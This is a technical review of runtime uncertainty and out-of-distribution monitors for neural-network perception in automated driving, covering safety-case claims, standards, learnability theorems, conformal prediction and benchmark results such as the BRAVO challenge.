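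AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, provides argument patterns for each stage of development from scoping to deployment. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, adapted their account of the lifecycle partly from AMLAS. In their account, monitoring checks whether design assumptions still hold once the system is in use.

The German project KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance") tried to produce evidence to go with the lists of concerns. Volkswagen led the project, which started in 2019 with 24 partners and a budget of €41 million and used pedestrian detection as its example. Hüger (2021), in the conference talk *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, reports that the partners were developing and evaluating about 80 mechanisms. He proposes Monte Carlo dropout to address unreliable confidence, for use "at design-time or run-time", but names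 only the concern and the method. For brittleness, the tendency of networks to fail under small disturbances, he also names a requirement, a metric and the evidence that would follow.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) extends the earlier lists to fourteen concerns. It also encourages developers to state which concerns their countermeasures address and to what extent. The extent to which an uncertainty score addresses a concern depends on which of the five claims the developer makes.

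### Finding gaps in the training data

Developers can run the network over recorded drives, label the images with the highest uncertainty and retrain on them. Czarnecki and Salay treat a low-confidence pedestrian detection as a sign of a possible weakness in the model, which developers should diagnose and fix. Willers and colleagues would also examine correct outputs with high uncertainty, since the network may have been correct by chance.

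This claim is fairly easy to support. Developers can spend one labelling budget on the most uncertain images and an equal budget on random images, retrain the network on each set, and count the safety-relevant errors on fresh test images. If the uncertain images reduce these errors more, the score is useful, even if it is slow to compute or misses some gaps.

Hodge and colleagues consider dropout and ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical applications at run time. They consider them suitable only for verification and for systems with low safety integrity levels, meaning systems whose failure adds little risk. This conflicts with Hüger's "or run-time". Hodge and colleagues take their judgement from earlier work and present no new experiment, so a particular detector might still perform well, but a developer who relies on dropout at run time would have to show that it does.

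Hodge and colleagues report a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the methods could not distinguish familiar images that the network had misclassified from unfamiliar images. A developer using such a detector might collect more unusual scenes when the problem was wrong labels on ordinary ones.

In a safety case, this claim helps show that the developers reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, but it does not quantify the remaining risk. If part of the ODD stays weakly covered, engineers can narrow the ODD, which Hodge and colleagues describe as current practice.

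### Removing a measured share of errors

The second claim concerns the vehicle in operation. Willers and colleagues suggest requiring the network to either detect every relevant object or report low confidence, so that the system can handle the situation safely. This would allow the network to miss a pedestrian as long as it reported low confidence when it did. As the previous section explained, an ordinary detector gives confidence scores only for objects it has drawn a box around, so reporting low confidence about a missed object requires a separate signal.

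Willers and colleagues also note that missing an object in one frame may not matter, because tracking software can fill the gap, but missing it in several consecutive frames is much more serious. The missed-warning rate should therefore count dangerous encounters rather than frames.

The share of errors the monitor must catch depends on how often the network errs. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that a German railway project, safe.trAIn, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate objective. "On demand" means each time the function is needed, for example when an obstacle is on the track. If a road vehicle had the same objective and its network missed 5% of pedestrians in clear weather, the monitor would have to catch 80% of the misses, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If fog raised the network's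 miss rate to 20%, the monitor would have to catch 95%. A monitor that still caught 80% would leave 4% of pedestrians with neither a detection nor a warning, which is four times the objective.

Safety engineers sometimes state such targets as a remaining accuracy rate, the share of all inputs on which the network is right and the monitor raises no alarm. For the runway detector in the first section, this rate would be 48.7%. A target of 95% allows silent failures on up to 5% of all inputs, because it doesn't specify what happens to the other 5%. The target therefore needs a second limit on the remaining error rate, the share of all inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm.

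To support the claim, testers need labelled errors for each named shift, at every severity the ODD allows. They have to fix the threshold beforehand and report false alarms alongside the errors caught. A good result in fog is not evidence of good performance in low sun. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and Hawkins, 2019) addresses the separate question of how much confidence such results deserve.

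### Probabilities for a planner

If the planner uses the network's probabilities directly, the monitor no longer has to reduce them to a yes-or-no warning. The planner can slow the car a little for a 2% chance of a pedestrian and a lot for 40%. McAllister and colleagues had this use in mind. Willers and colleagues suggest a related use, weighting conflicting outputs from different sensors by their confidence.

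Czarnecki and Salay distinguish two ways to obtain the probability. The network can output a distribution over possible states, such as "standing still" and "about to cross", or it can output a single state, and the developers use test results to estimate how often that state is wrong. The second way needs no special technique, but it assigns the same uncertainty to every output of the same kind unless the developers break the test results down by conditions the vehicle can recognise.

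This claim requires calibration in each situation where the planner relies on the probabilities, because a good average can hide dangerous errors in one situation. Suppose the planner brakes when the probability that a pedestrian is in a patch of road exceeds 1%. The network gives many patches a probability of 0.5%, which is correct in clear weather. In fog, 5% of the patches with that score contain pedestrians, so the car fails to brake when it should. If only 2% of the patches with that score come from foggy images, the gap between the stated and actual probability across all of them is 0.09 percentage points (0.02 × 4.5), which would look excellent in a test report.

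Testers would have to report calibration separately by weather, distance and type of object, with enough examples of each. Willers and colleagues mention the maximum calibration error, which gives the gap in the worst confidence bin instead of the average gap, but it wouldn't help here because the foggy and clear patches fall into the same bin. They also warn that both measures depend heavily on the number of bins, so a safety case that reports either should state how many bins the testers used and why.

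### Recognising the limits of the ODD

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, requires the system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when it is about to leave the ODD. The manufacturer must define these limits in measurable terms. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, where a driver remains available, and requires the system to recognise the situations in which it must hand back control. Neither regulation prescribes a neural network, an uncertainty score or a novelty detector for these tasks.

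Hodge and colleagues go further, saying that knowing when a system leaves its ODD "is the job of" OOD detection. That is true only if OOD detection includes every kind of check against the ODD. Comparing camera images with the training data is not enough, because training data can extend beyond the ODD, as the runway images in the first section did.

Many limits can be checked more directly. A map and a position show whether the car is on a motorway, and a rain sensor measures rain. Fog is harder to check, and a monitor that estimates visibility from the camera image could provide useful support. The evidence would be drives on both sides of each limit, labelled by measured conditions rather than by resemblance to the training data, and the system's response times.

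Anticipation requires a different source of information, because a score for the current image can't show that a bridge two kilometres ahead is closed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that has to take a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge is closed. If the tunnel lies outside the ODD, the car has to get that information from a map or a traffic service before it enters.

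The right monitor also depends on how fast the change happens. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed comparing the mix of objects on the road with the mix assumed in design. This takes many observations, so it could reveal over weeks that a new kind of scooter has become common, but it is far too slow to detect a sudden fog bank. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to cover both rapid and gradual changes. In practice, that probably means separate monitors, with a fallback for rapid changes and an update to the network and its safety case for gradual ones.

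### Flagging unknown inputs at a stated rate

The strongest claim is that the monitor will flag a given share of inputs that nobody foresaw. Hodge and colleagues want developers to state the requirement in numbers. The safety case for SMIRK relies on an autoencoder to reject unfamiliar inputs. For trains, Thomas and Conrad list OOD checking among the measures that can compensate for a learned component's errors.

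It is hard to build a test set for measuring a monitor's detection rate, because the relevant population is everything the developers failed to foresee, and any examples they collect are no longer unforeseen. Hodge and colleagues also note that measured performance depends heavily on the choice of OOD samples. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of deer and 40% of overturned trailers. It would flag 93% of the objects in a test set with nine deer for every trailer, but 70% on a road where the two are equally common. A developer who states a single rate is therefore in effect assuming what mix of objects the vehicle will encounter.

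Developers can avoid this by stating the rate separately for named kinds of object. This is reasonable, but they must then extend the argument from the named objects to unnamed ones. That extension is doubtful because unknown objects can share features with known ones, as the trailer can with a car. Hodge and colleagues describe the gap in performance between these close cases and obviously foreign inputs as an open problem. The training data of large pretrained models may also include the supposedly unknown test objects, which would make the test too easy.

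A high rate would still not show that the vehicle is safe. Hodge and colleagues say that some researchers judge safety by the accuracy of their OOD detectors and so "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD", where ID stands for in distribution. They point out that a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. They also warn against treating every OOD input as unsafe. In an example from earlier work, a ground robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but a neural network may output high uncertainty there.

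A warning of this kind shows that the safety case no longer covers the situation, because the evidence for the safety case came from other conditions. The situation may or may not be dangerous. The robot loses only a little time by stopping under the black ceiling, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of an unusual but harmless advertisement on a truck may cause an accident. Hodge and colleagues therefore favour detectors that ignore features irrelevant to the task, though making a detector less sensitive to harmless changes can also make it miss small differences that matter.

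Very few publications on OOD detection report how long the method takes to run, and even fewer give a worst-case time. A safety case for a moving vehicle needs the worst-case time, because a warning that usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second will sometimes arrive too late.

### What the standards leave to the developer

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A network that overlooks a trailer because it learned nothing about trailers has no fault in this sense. That case falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. It was published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It requires developers to find the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from them, and set criteria for how much risk may remain.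 A runtime monitor can help reduce the risk, but developers must choose the numerical targets themselves.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the newest of these documents and the first in the series devoted to AI in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO uses before a subject is ready for a full standard. Thomas and Conrad say it complements the other two by addressing unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of AI components, as well as by systematic and hardware errors. It gives guidance on architectures in which other components compensate for the learned component's weaknesses. Thomas and Conrad call this guidance generic and expect developers to adapt it to the hazards of each application.

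UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address. It does not set a minimum level of safety performance. A developer could use any of the five claims in such a case if the evidence supports it.

In 2020, Willers and colleagues wrote that developers often can't derive the threshold for "safe" analytically, and hoped work on standards would settle suitable values. Thomas and Conrad found in 2025 that no universally accepted set of rules existed for safety-critical machine learning, in rail or any other industry. So two manufacturers can follow the same standards and set very different limits on missed warnings, and whoever assesses each safety case must decide whether the limit is low enough.

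## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

The strongest claim in the previous section was that a monitor flags unknown inputs at a stated rate. Developers cannot test this claim on inputs that nobody has collected, so a mathematical proof would be valuable. Theorists have proved several relevant results since 2018, some of them discouraging. The positive results all assume something about where unknown inputs lie or how they arise, and a developer would have to defend that assumption in the safety case.

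### Confidence far from the training data

Many perception networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, *t*) for an input *t*. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network can become almost certain about an input because the input is far from the training data.

A made-up classifier shows how. It tells pedestrians from cars by a single number *x*, the height of an object divided by its width. In the training images, cars have values between 0.5 and 1 and pedestrians between 2 and 4. The network has one ReLU unit and two logits:

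*z*(pedestrian) = 2 · max(0, *x* − 1)  and  *z*(car) = 1

| Object | *x* | Pedestrian logit | Confidence in "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pedestrian | 3 | 4 | 0.953 |
| Slimmest pedestrian in training | 4 | 6 | 0.993 |
| Signpost | 10 | 18 | 0.99999996 |

The signpost gets a higher confidence than any pedestrian in the training data, so any confidence threshold that flags the signpost also flags all of those pedestrians. Temperature scaling doesn't change this confidence order. The energy score also fails, because low energy is treated as a sign that an input is familiar, and the signpost scores about −18 while the average pedestrian scores about −4.

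The general proof uses the same reasoning. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line, which eventually enters a final region and stays there. In that region, the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax value approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rates in any region. The toy network breaks this assumption below *x* = 1, where both logits are flat, but Hein and colleagues consider such ties hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

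The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by scaling up images of random noise until each network was 99.9% confident, then clipping the pixels to the valid range. On four ordinary networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. With the limit on pixel values, failure is no longer certain, but the limit offers little protection.

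They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. Average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes. The training helped with images that look very different from the known classes, so it may not help with an overturned trailer, which looks similar to a truck.

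Changing the architecture can provide a guarantee. Hein and colleagues proved that in radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training inputs, confidence spreads evenly over the classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. However, this guarantee may take effect only very far from the data. If the toy classifier had an extra class with a logit of 0.1*x*², that class would win only above *x* ≈ 19, and the classifier would still label the signpost a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9997.

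These theorems don't provide a detection rate, but Hein's result rules out the argument that a network's confidence must fall as inputs become less familiar. The result also applies to each member of an ensemble of ReLU networks. Far from the training data, the ensemble can therefore flag an unfamiliar input only if its members become confident in different classes.

### When familiar data are enough to learn a detector

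A distance measure would have caught the signpost, because 10 is far from anything between 2 and 4. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector trained only on familiar data is bound to succeed. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best detector in its model class as the familiar data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unknown distributions under consideration. The answer therefore depends on which pairs one allows:

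| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Unknown inputs overlap with familiar ones, and the model class contains detectors that avoid either kind of error on its own | No |
| No overlap, infinitely many possible inputs, fully connected neural network | No |
| No overlap, finitely many possible inputs, large enough network | Yes |
| Finitely many possible familiar distributions in a bounded space, each with one detector that is near-optimal whatever unknown distribution comes with it | Yes |
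| Probability densities within fixed bounds, a perfect detector in the model class, and limits on the size of the space and the class | Yes |
| A minimum gap between familiar and unknown inputs in a bounded, closed space, with a suitable model class | Yes |

Overlap between familiar and unknown inputs causes failure because familiar data don't show how common unknown inputs are. Suppose that in thick fog some trailers look exactly like cars, and that these ambiguous views make up 20% of familiar inputs and 30% of unknown ones. A detector can flag all the ambiguous views, which produces false alarms on 20% of familiar inputs, or pass them all, which misses 30% of unknown ones. If unknown inputs make up a share α of all inputs, the overall error rates are 0.2(1 − α) for flagging and 0.3α for passing, so flagging is better only when α is above 0.4. An algorithm trained only on familiar data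 cannot determine whether α is above 0.4. An engineer could sensibly decide in advance that missed warnings are worse than false alarms and flag every ambiguous view, but would then have to accept the false alarms.

With no overlap, the result for neural networks depends on whether the number of possible inputs is finite. It is finite for a digital camera, but that helps very little because the number of possible 1920 by 1080 colour images has about 15 million digits. A guarantee that takes effect as the data grow could require a number of training images comparable to the number of possible images.

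Garov and Chaudhuri proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that a lack of overlap between familiar and unknown inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the model class and no fixed limit on the number of samples. Their proof uses detectors that each flag one point on the line from 0 to 1. However many familiar points the algorithm has seen, infinitely many others could be the unknown one. To be sure of catching it, the algorithm would have to flag them all, including familiar points it hasn't seen yet. If α is the share of inputs that are unknown, no learning rule can get its expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. When 1% of inputs are unknown, that limit is 0.99%, hardly better than the 1% error rate of a monitor that never warns. The proof also disproved a conjecture by Fang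 and colleagues that a limited model class containing a perfect detector would be enough.

The situation is much better if every unknown input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training sample and flag the rest. It misses no unknown inputs, because none lies that close to a training sample. Adding training data reduces false alarms without causing misses. This is almost the nearest-neighbour detector described earlier, with τ as its threshold.

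If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known, limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many samples they need. The number may be enormous, since covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ takes at least 3.9 billion balls, and many detectors use hundreds of features. Real features probably occupy only a small part of their space, which may be one reason distance measures work in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. They also show that a smooth density can replace the gap. If the density of unknown inputs can't rise abruptly next to familiar ones, small enough balls contain few unknown inputs.

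The theorem about the gap supports a stated detection rate of 100%. But the developer has to know τ in advance and can't estimate it from familiar data, because it depends on the unknown inputs. If an overturned trailer activates nearly the same features as a car, the gap may not exist at any useful size. In the safety case, τ would be an assumption for which the developer would need evidence.

An extended version of the theory, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves impossibility results for AUROC as well as for the error rate, so measuring success by AUROC instead doesn't avoid the problem. Both versions conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

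### Why a density model doesn't settle the matter

Density models, which are used to flag images with a low likelihood, can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and a monitor that flags low likelihoods would flag the familiar images first.

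Two other types of density model had the same problem. It also appeared throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the data. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so inputs that lie close to the training data's average and vary less than the training data get higher densities than the training data. Fog reduces contrast, so a density model trained in clear weather might give foggy roads higher densities than clear ones.

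A better model would not necessarily solve this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the model has learned the true density exactly. They show that the ranking of inputs still depends on how the data are encoded. If an invertible function *f* re-encodes an input *x*, the density changes according to

p(*f*(*x*)) = p(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

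for one dimension, with a determinant in place of the derivative for more. Let *x* be the average brightness of an image, from 0 to 1, with density 2*x*, so dark images have the lowest density. Storing *x*² instead gives a density of 2*x* / 2*x* = 1, and no image stands out. Storing *x*⁴ gives 2*x* / 4*x*³ = 1/(2*x*²), and now dark images have the highest density. The images are the same each time, and cameras do store brightness as a power of the light they receive.

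Le Lan and Dinh hold that with unlimited data and capacity, a detector's result shouldn't depend on how inputs are encoded. Nobody picks an encoding to fool the monitor, and some encodings suit the task better than others, but choosing a suitable one requires knowledge about anomalies that the density doesn't contain. Le Lan and Dinh want developers to state this knowledge openly. Dividing the density of familiar inputs by the density of unknown ones would also solve the problem, because the derivative from the change of encoding cancels out, but it requires a model of the unknown inputs.

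The title of Li and colleagues' (2025) paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fits the scores discussed here. Softmax confidence compares only the known classes, a feature distance relies on features learned for another purpose, and a density depends on how the inputs are encoded. The theorem about the gap partly addresses this criticism. Distance is a good way to detect unknown inputs if they lie apart from familiar ones in the chosen features, but the developer still has to show that they do.

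### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any score, however poor, and sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It requires examples that are exchangeable, which means that every order of the examples, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. To limit missed warnings, an engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Collect *n* perception errors and give each a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs.
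2. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th lowest as the threshold.
3. Warn whenever a new input scores at or above the threshold.

The monitor misses a new error only if its score falls below the threshold, which puts it among the *k* lowest of all *n* + 1 errors. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new error, so

P(missed warning) ≤ *k* / (*n* + 1)

With 99 errors and the lowest score as the threshold, the bound on the chance of missing a new error is 1%. It holds for any network, image size and score. A useless score still meets the bound but produces many false alarms, because the lowest of 99 error scores will then lie below most scores of correct outputs. If the engineer instead sets a high threshold using the scores of correct outputs, the same reasoning limits the false alarm rate.

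The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineer might have collected. If the scores are continuous, the chance that a particular set gives a true missed-warning rate above 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 299 errors, the same number as in the test of goal G2.

After a distribution shift, we can no longer assume that every rank is equally likely. If errors in fog tend to have lower scores than the errors the engineer collected in clear weather, they fall below the threshold more often than *k* / (*n* + 1). Suppose 5% of the errors on the road come from a kind of scene missing from the collected set, and the rest are exchangeable with the collected errors. The best available bound on the miss rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, because the monitor might miss every error from the new kind of scene. If all the errors come from new kinds of scenes,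 the bound is 100%.

Weighted conformal prediction repairs some of this. It gives each collected error the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

where *p* is the density of errors in the collected set and *q* the density on the road. The engineer then uses weighted ranks. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the scores behave as before under each condition. Say 20 of 1,000 collected errors come from fog, but the vehicle will operate where fog accounts for 40% of errors. Each foggy error gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, and each of the others a weight of 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61.

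The weights reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², from 1,000 errors to about 120. A new foggy error would also have almost 2% of the total weight, so the monitor could guarantee a 1% missed-warning rate on this basis only by flagging every foggy input. The engineer also has to know the 40%, and an error in that figure carries over to the guarantee. If the collected set contains no fog, *p* is zero and the weight is undefined. The same happens with an unknown object that no collected example resembles.

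Driving adds a further difficulty because consecutive frames are closely related and so not exchangeable with frames from other drives. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, addressed this for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its network was trained on clear mornings. In 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft left the runway every time. Sinha and colleagues adapted a conformal method so that the guarantee covers all of the monitor's decisions in a run, and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than were used to train the network.

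Sinha and colleagues state that their calibration requires examples of the unfamiliar conditions. They have in mind a developer who knows that a new setting will differ and makes some trial runs there first. This works well for a claim about rain on a runway, which the developer can name and reproduce, but it doesn't support a rate for objects that nobody anticipated.

### Sampling unknown inputs

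Testing a finished monitor on a sample of novel inputs requires no theory of where such inputs lie. The arithmetic is the same as for goal G2. If testers draw 300 independent novel inputs at random from some population and the monitor flags them all, they can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that population is below about 1%. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n* for *n* inputs, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. If the monitor misses one input, the testers need 473 inputs to support the 1% limit.

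This result covers even kinds of object that are absent from the sample, as long as the sample is random. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the population will be missing from 300 draws 74% of the time, but a monitor that never detects that kind has a miss rate only 0.1 percentage points higher as a result. The result holds only while the mix of objects stays the same. If the undetected kind is a new delivery robot that grows to 10% of unknown objects, the miss rate rises to at least 10%, and the old test result would not reflect the increase.

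Developers who state separate rates for named kinds of object can estimate the chance that the next object will belong to a kind they haven't seen. By the Good-Turing formula, this is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 45 of the 300 objects were each the only one of their kind in the sample, about 15% of future unknown objects would belong to kinds with no test result. This estimate, too, assumes that future objects come from the same population.

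Testers can define such a population, for example all the objects unknown to the network that a particular fleet encounters on German motorways in one year. If the fleet encountered one unknown object per 10,000 kilometres (an invented figure), a sample of 300 would take three million kilometres of driving. The testers would also have to find the objects without using the monitor. If they reviewed only the frames it had flagged, even a very poor monitor would appear to have missed nothing.

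"All unknowns" is not a population of this kind, because nothing determines how often each member occurs. If every possible image is treated as equally likely, almost all of them are noise, so a monitor could detect nearly all of them and still miss every trailer. Equal weighting also depends on how images are encoded, since the change of encoding that Le Lan and Dinh describe turns equal densities into unequal ones. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate even the complete ODD, because the data have so many dimensions. The set of all unknown inputs is harder still to validate because it has no boundary. A developer can defend a 1% limit for the objects that one fleet encountered in one region during one period. Extending that limit to other regions or later years requires evidence that their mix of unknown objects is similar.

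## Experiments on whether warnings track errors when weather, sensors or places change

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when fog or a new camera changes the errors a monitor has to catch. To measure how much worse the warnings become in practice, experimenters use recorded images in which the classes stay the same but the appearance changes, and check whether the monitor warns more often as the network makes more errors. A network that performs badly in fog can still be fairly safe if nearly all its errors trigger a warning. The dangerous case is a network that makes many more errors while the monitor warns about as often as before.

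### Calibration under increasing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, giving 80 shifted versions of each test set with the original labels. The methods included plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes per image, and ensembles of ten networks.

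Accuracy fell and calibration error rose for every method as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortions. Ensembles performed best under distortion, followed by dropout, temperature scaling and plain softmax. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage probably didn't come from size alone.

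Applying dropout only before the last layer, which saves computation, did worse than plain softmax on the shifted images. The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over each weight did best under shift, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. A developer can't assume that a ranking from small test images will hold for road scenes.

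The loss of calibration undermines the forecast of silent errors described earlier. In an invented example, the outputs that pass a monitor in clear weather have an average confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are right. In fog, the average confidence falls only slightly, to 0.90, while the share that are right falls to 70%. For 1,000 outputs that pass the monitor in fog, the forecast is 100 silent errors, but the actual number is 300.

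Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles and dropout were more often right when their confidence was high. That suggests fewer silent errors, but the paper doesn't report a missed-warning rate at a fixed false alarm rate, so its results don't show what share of the errors a monitor would catch.

### Well calibrated and still missing errors

By 2024, some networks stayed well calibrated when test images differed from their training images. The evidence comes from a street-scene competition that Vu, Valle and colleagues organised and described in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024). It received nearly 100 submissions. In the main track, teams trained segmentation networks only on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. The organisers tested the networks on real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, and on Cityscapes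 images with artificial raindrops on the lens, light flares, inserted objects, or altered road and pavement surfaces.

One of the competition's measures, FPR@95, is the missed-warning rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The organisers set the threshold so that 95% of correctly labelled pixels pass, then count the share of wrongly labelled pixels that also pass. This measure differs from the FPR95 in the first section, which concerns OOD images. A monitor that flagged pixels at random would miss 95% of the errors.

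The table also gives the mean intersection over union (IoU), the usual accuracy measure for segmentation. The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the labellers assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

| Network | Mean IoU | Calibration error | Wrong pixels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large), simple output layer | 76% | 1.7% | 38% |
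| DINOv2 (giant), Mask2Former output stage | 78% | 5.0% | 64% |
| DeiT III (small), simple output layer | 45% | 1.7% | 54% |
| "Ensemble C" | 74% | 52.7% | 35% |
| SegFormer, a baseline | 67% | 30.7% | 72% |
| Mask2Former, a baseline | 67% | 55.1% | 83% |

DINOv2 is a foundation model, a large network pretrained without labels on a vast image collection. One team added a simple output layer and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. Its calibration error was only 1.7% without any calibration step, and its AUROC for separating right pixels from wrong ones was high, at 0.92, yet the network missed 38% of its errors.

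The ensemble missed the fewest errors, despite a calibration error of 53%. Its scores were useless as probabilities, but they ranked errors against correct pixels slightly better. DeiT III was pretrained on a much smaller collection and had the same calibration error, so pretraining on a vast collection does not explain the good calibration. Vu and colleagues call for further investigation into why these calibration errors are so low.

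They also report that more accurate networks tended to be worse at identifying their own errors. The precision-recall measure they used tends to rise when errors are more common, and they acknowledge that rarer errors might explain the pattern. The missed-warning rate doesn't have this problem, and it fell from 44% to 38% of errors as mean IoU rose from 67% to 78% across four sizes of DINOv2 with the same output layer. The output stage made more difference than the size. With Mask2Former as the output stage, the giant version of DINOv2 was the most accurate network in the table but missed 64% of its errors.

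These averages combine real bad weather with synthetic changes, so they don't give a missed-warning rate for fog or night alone. They are also calculated over pixels, so an overlooked pedestrian hardly affects them. A safety case needs the share of overlooked people and vehicles that would have triggered a warning, which these averages don't provide. The competition used DINOv2 as the perception network itself, so the results don't show how well it would work as a separate monitor beside an ordinary network.

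### Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors

The giant DINOv2 network with the Mask2Former output stage was the best of its team's versions at finding unknown objects. It could flag 95% of their pixels while wrongly flagging only 4.5% of other pixels, but it missed 64% of its errors on known classes. Across all submissions, scores for unknown objects and for known classes were practically uncorrelated.

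Guérin and colleagues tested this difference. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of OOD images: three with other classes, three with changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make the network fail. They tested two networks on each pair, for a total of 54 scenarios.

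The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging exactly the images they knew to be OOD, and counted how many of the network's errors this caught. When the OOD images showed new classes, every output on them was wrong, so this should have been the detector's best case. It still missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these scenarios, because the network also made errors on familiar images. On distorted and attacked images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

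Even the 7% is optimistic, because it depends on how many OOD images the test contains. The network in the brightness example correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If half the test images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses about 6% of the network's errors. If only 1% do, which is probably closer to ordinary driving, it misses 86%, because most of the errors are then on images of familiar classes.

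The first section's accuracies on brightened images allow a similar calculation for a covariate shift. The table assumes equal numbers of ordinary and brightened images and a detector that flags all the brightened images and no others.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Missed-warning rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 24% | 46% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 12% | 37% |
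| 4 | 37.9% | 9% | 29% |

The perfect detector does worst on the mildest shift, where most outputs are still right and a larger share of the errors are on ordinary images. Mild shifts may also be the most common on the road, since light haze is more frequent than dense fog.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of each feature in the training data and flags anything outside it, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on OOD images. A developer who picked a monitor from a ranking of OOD detectors could therefore overlook the one that catches the most errors.

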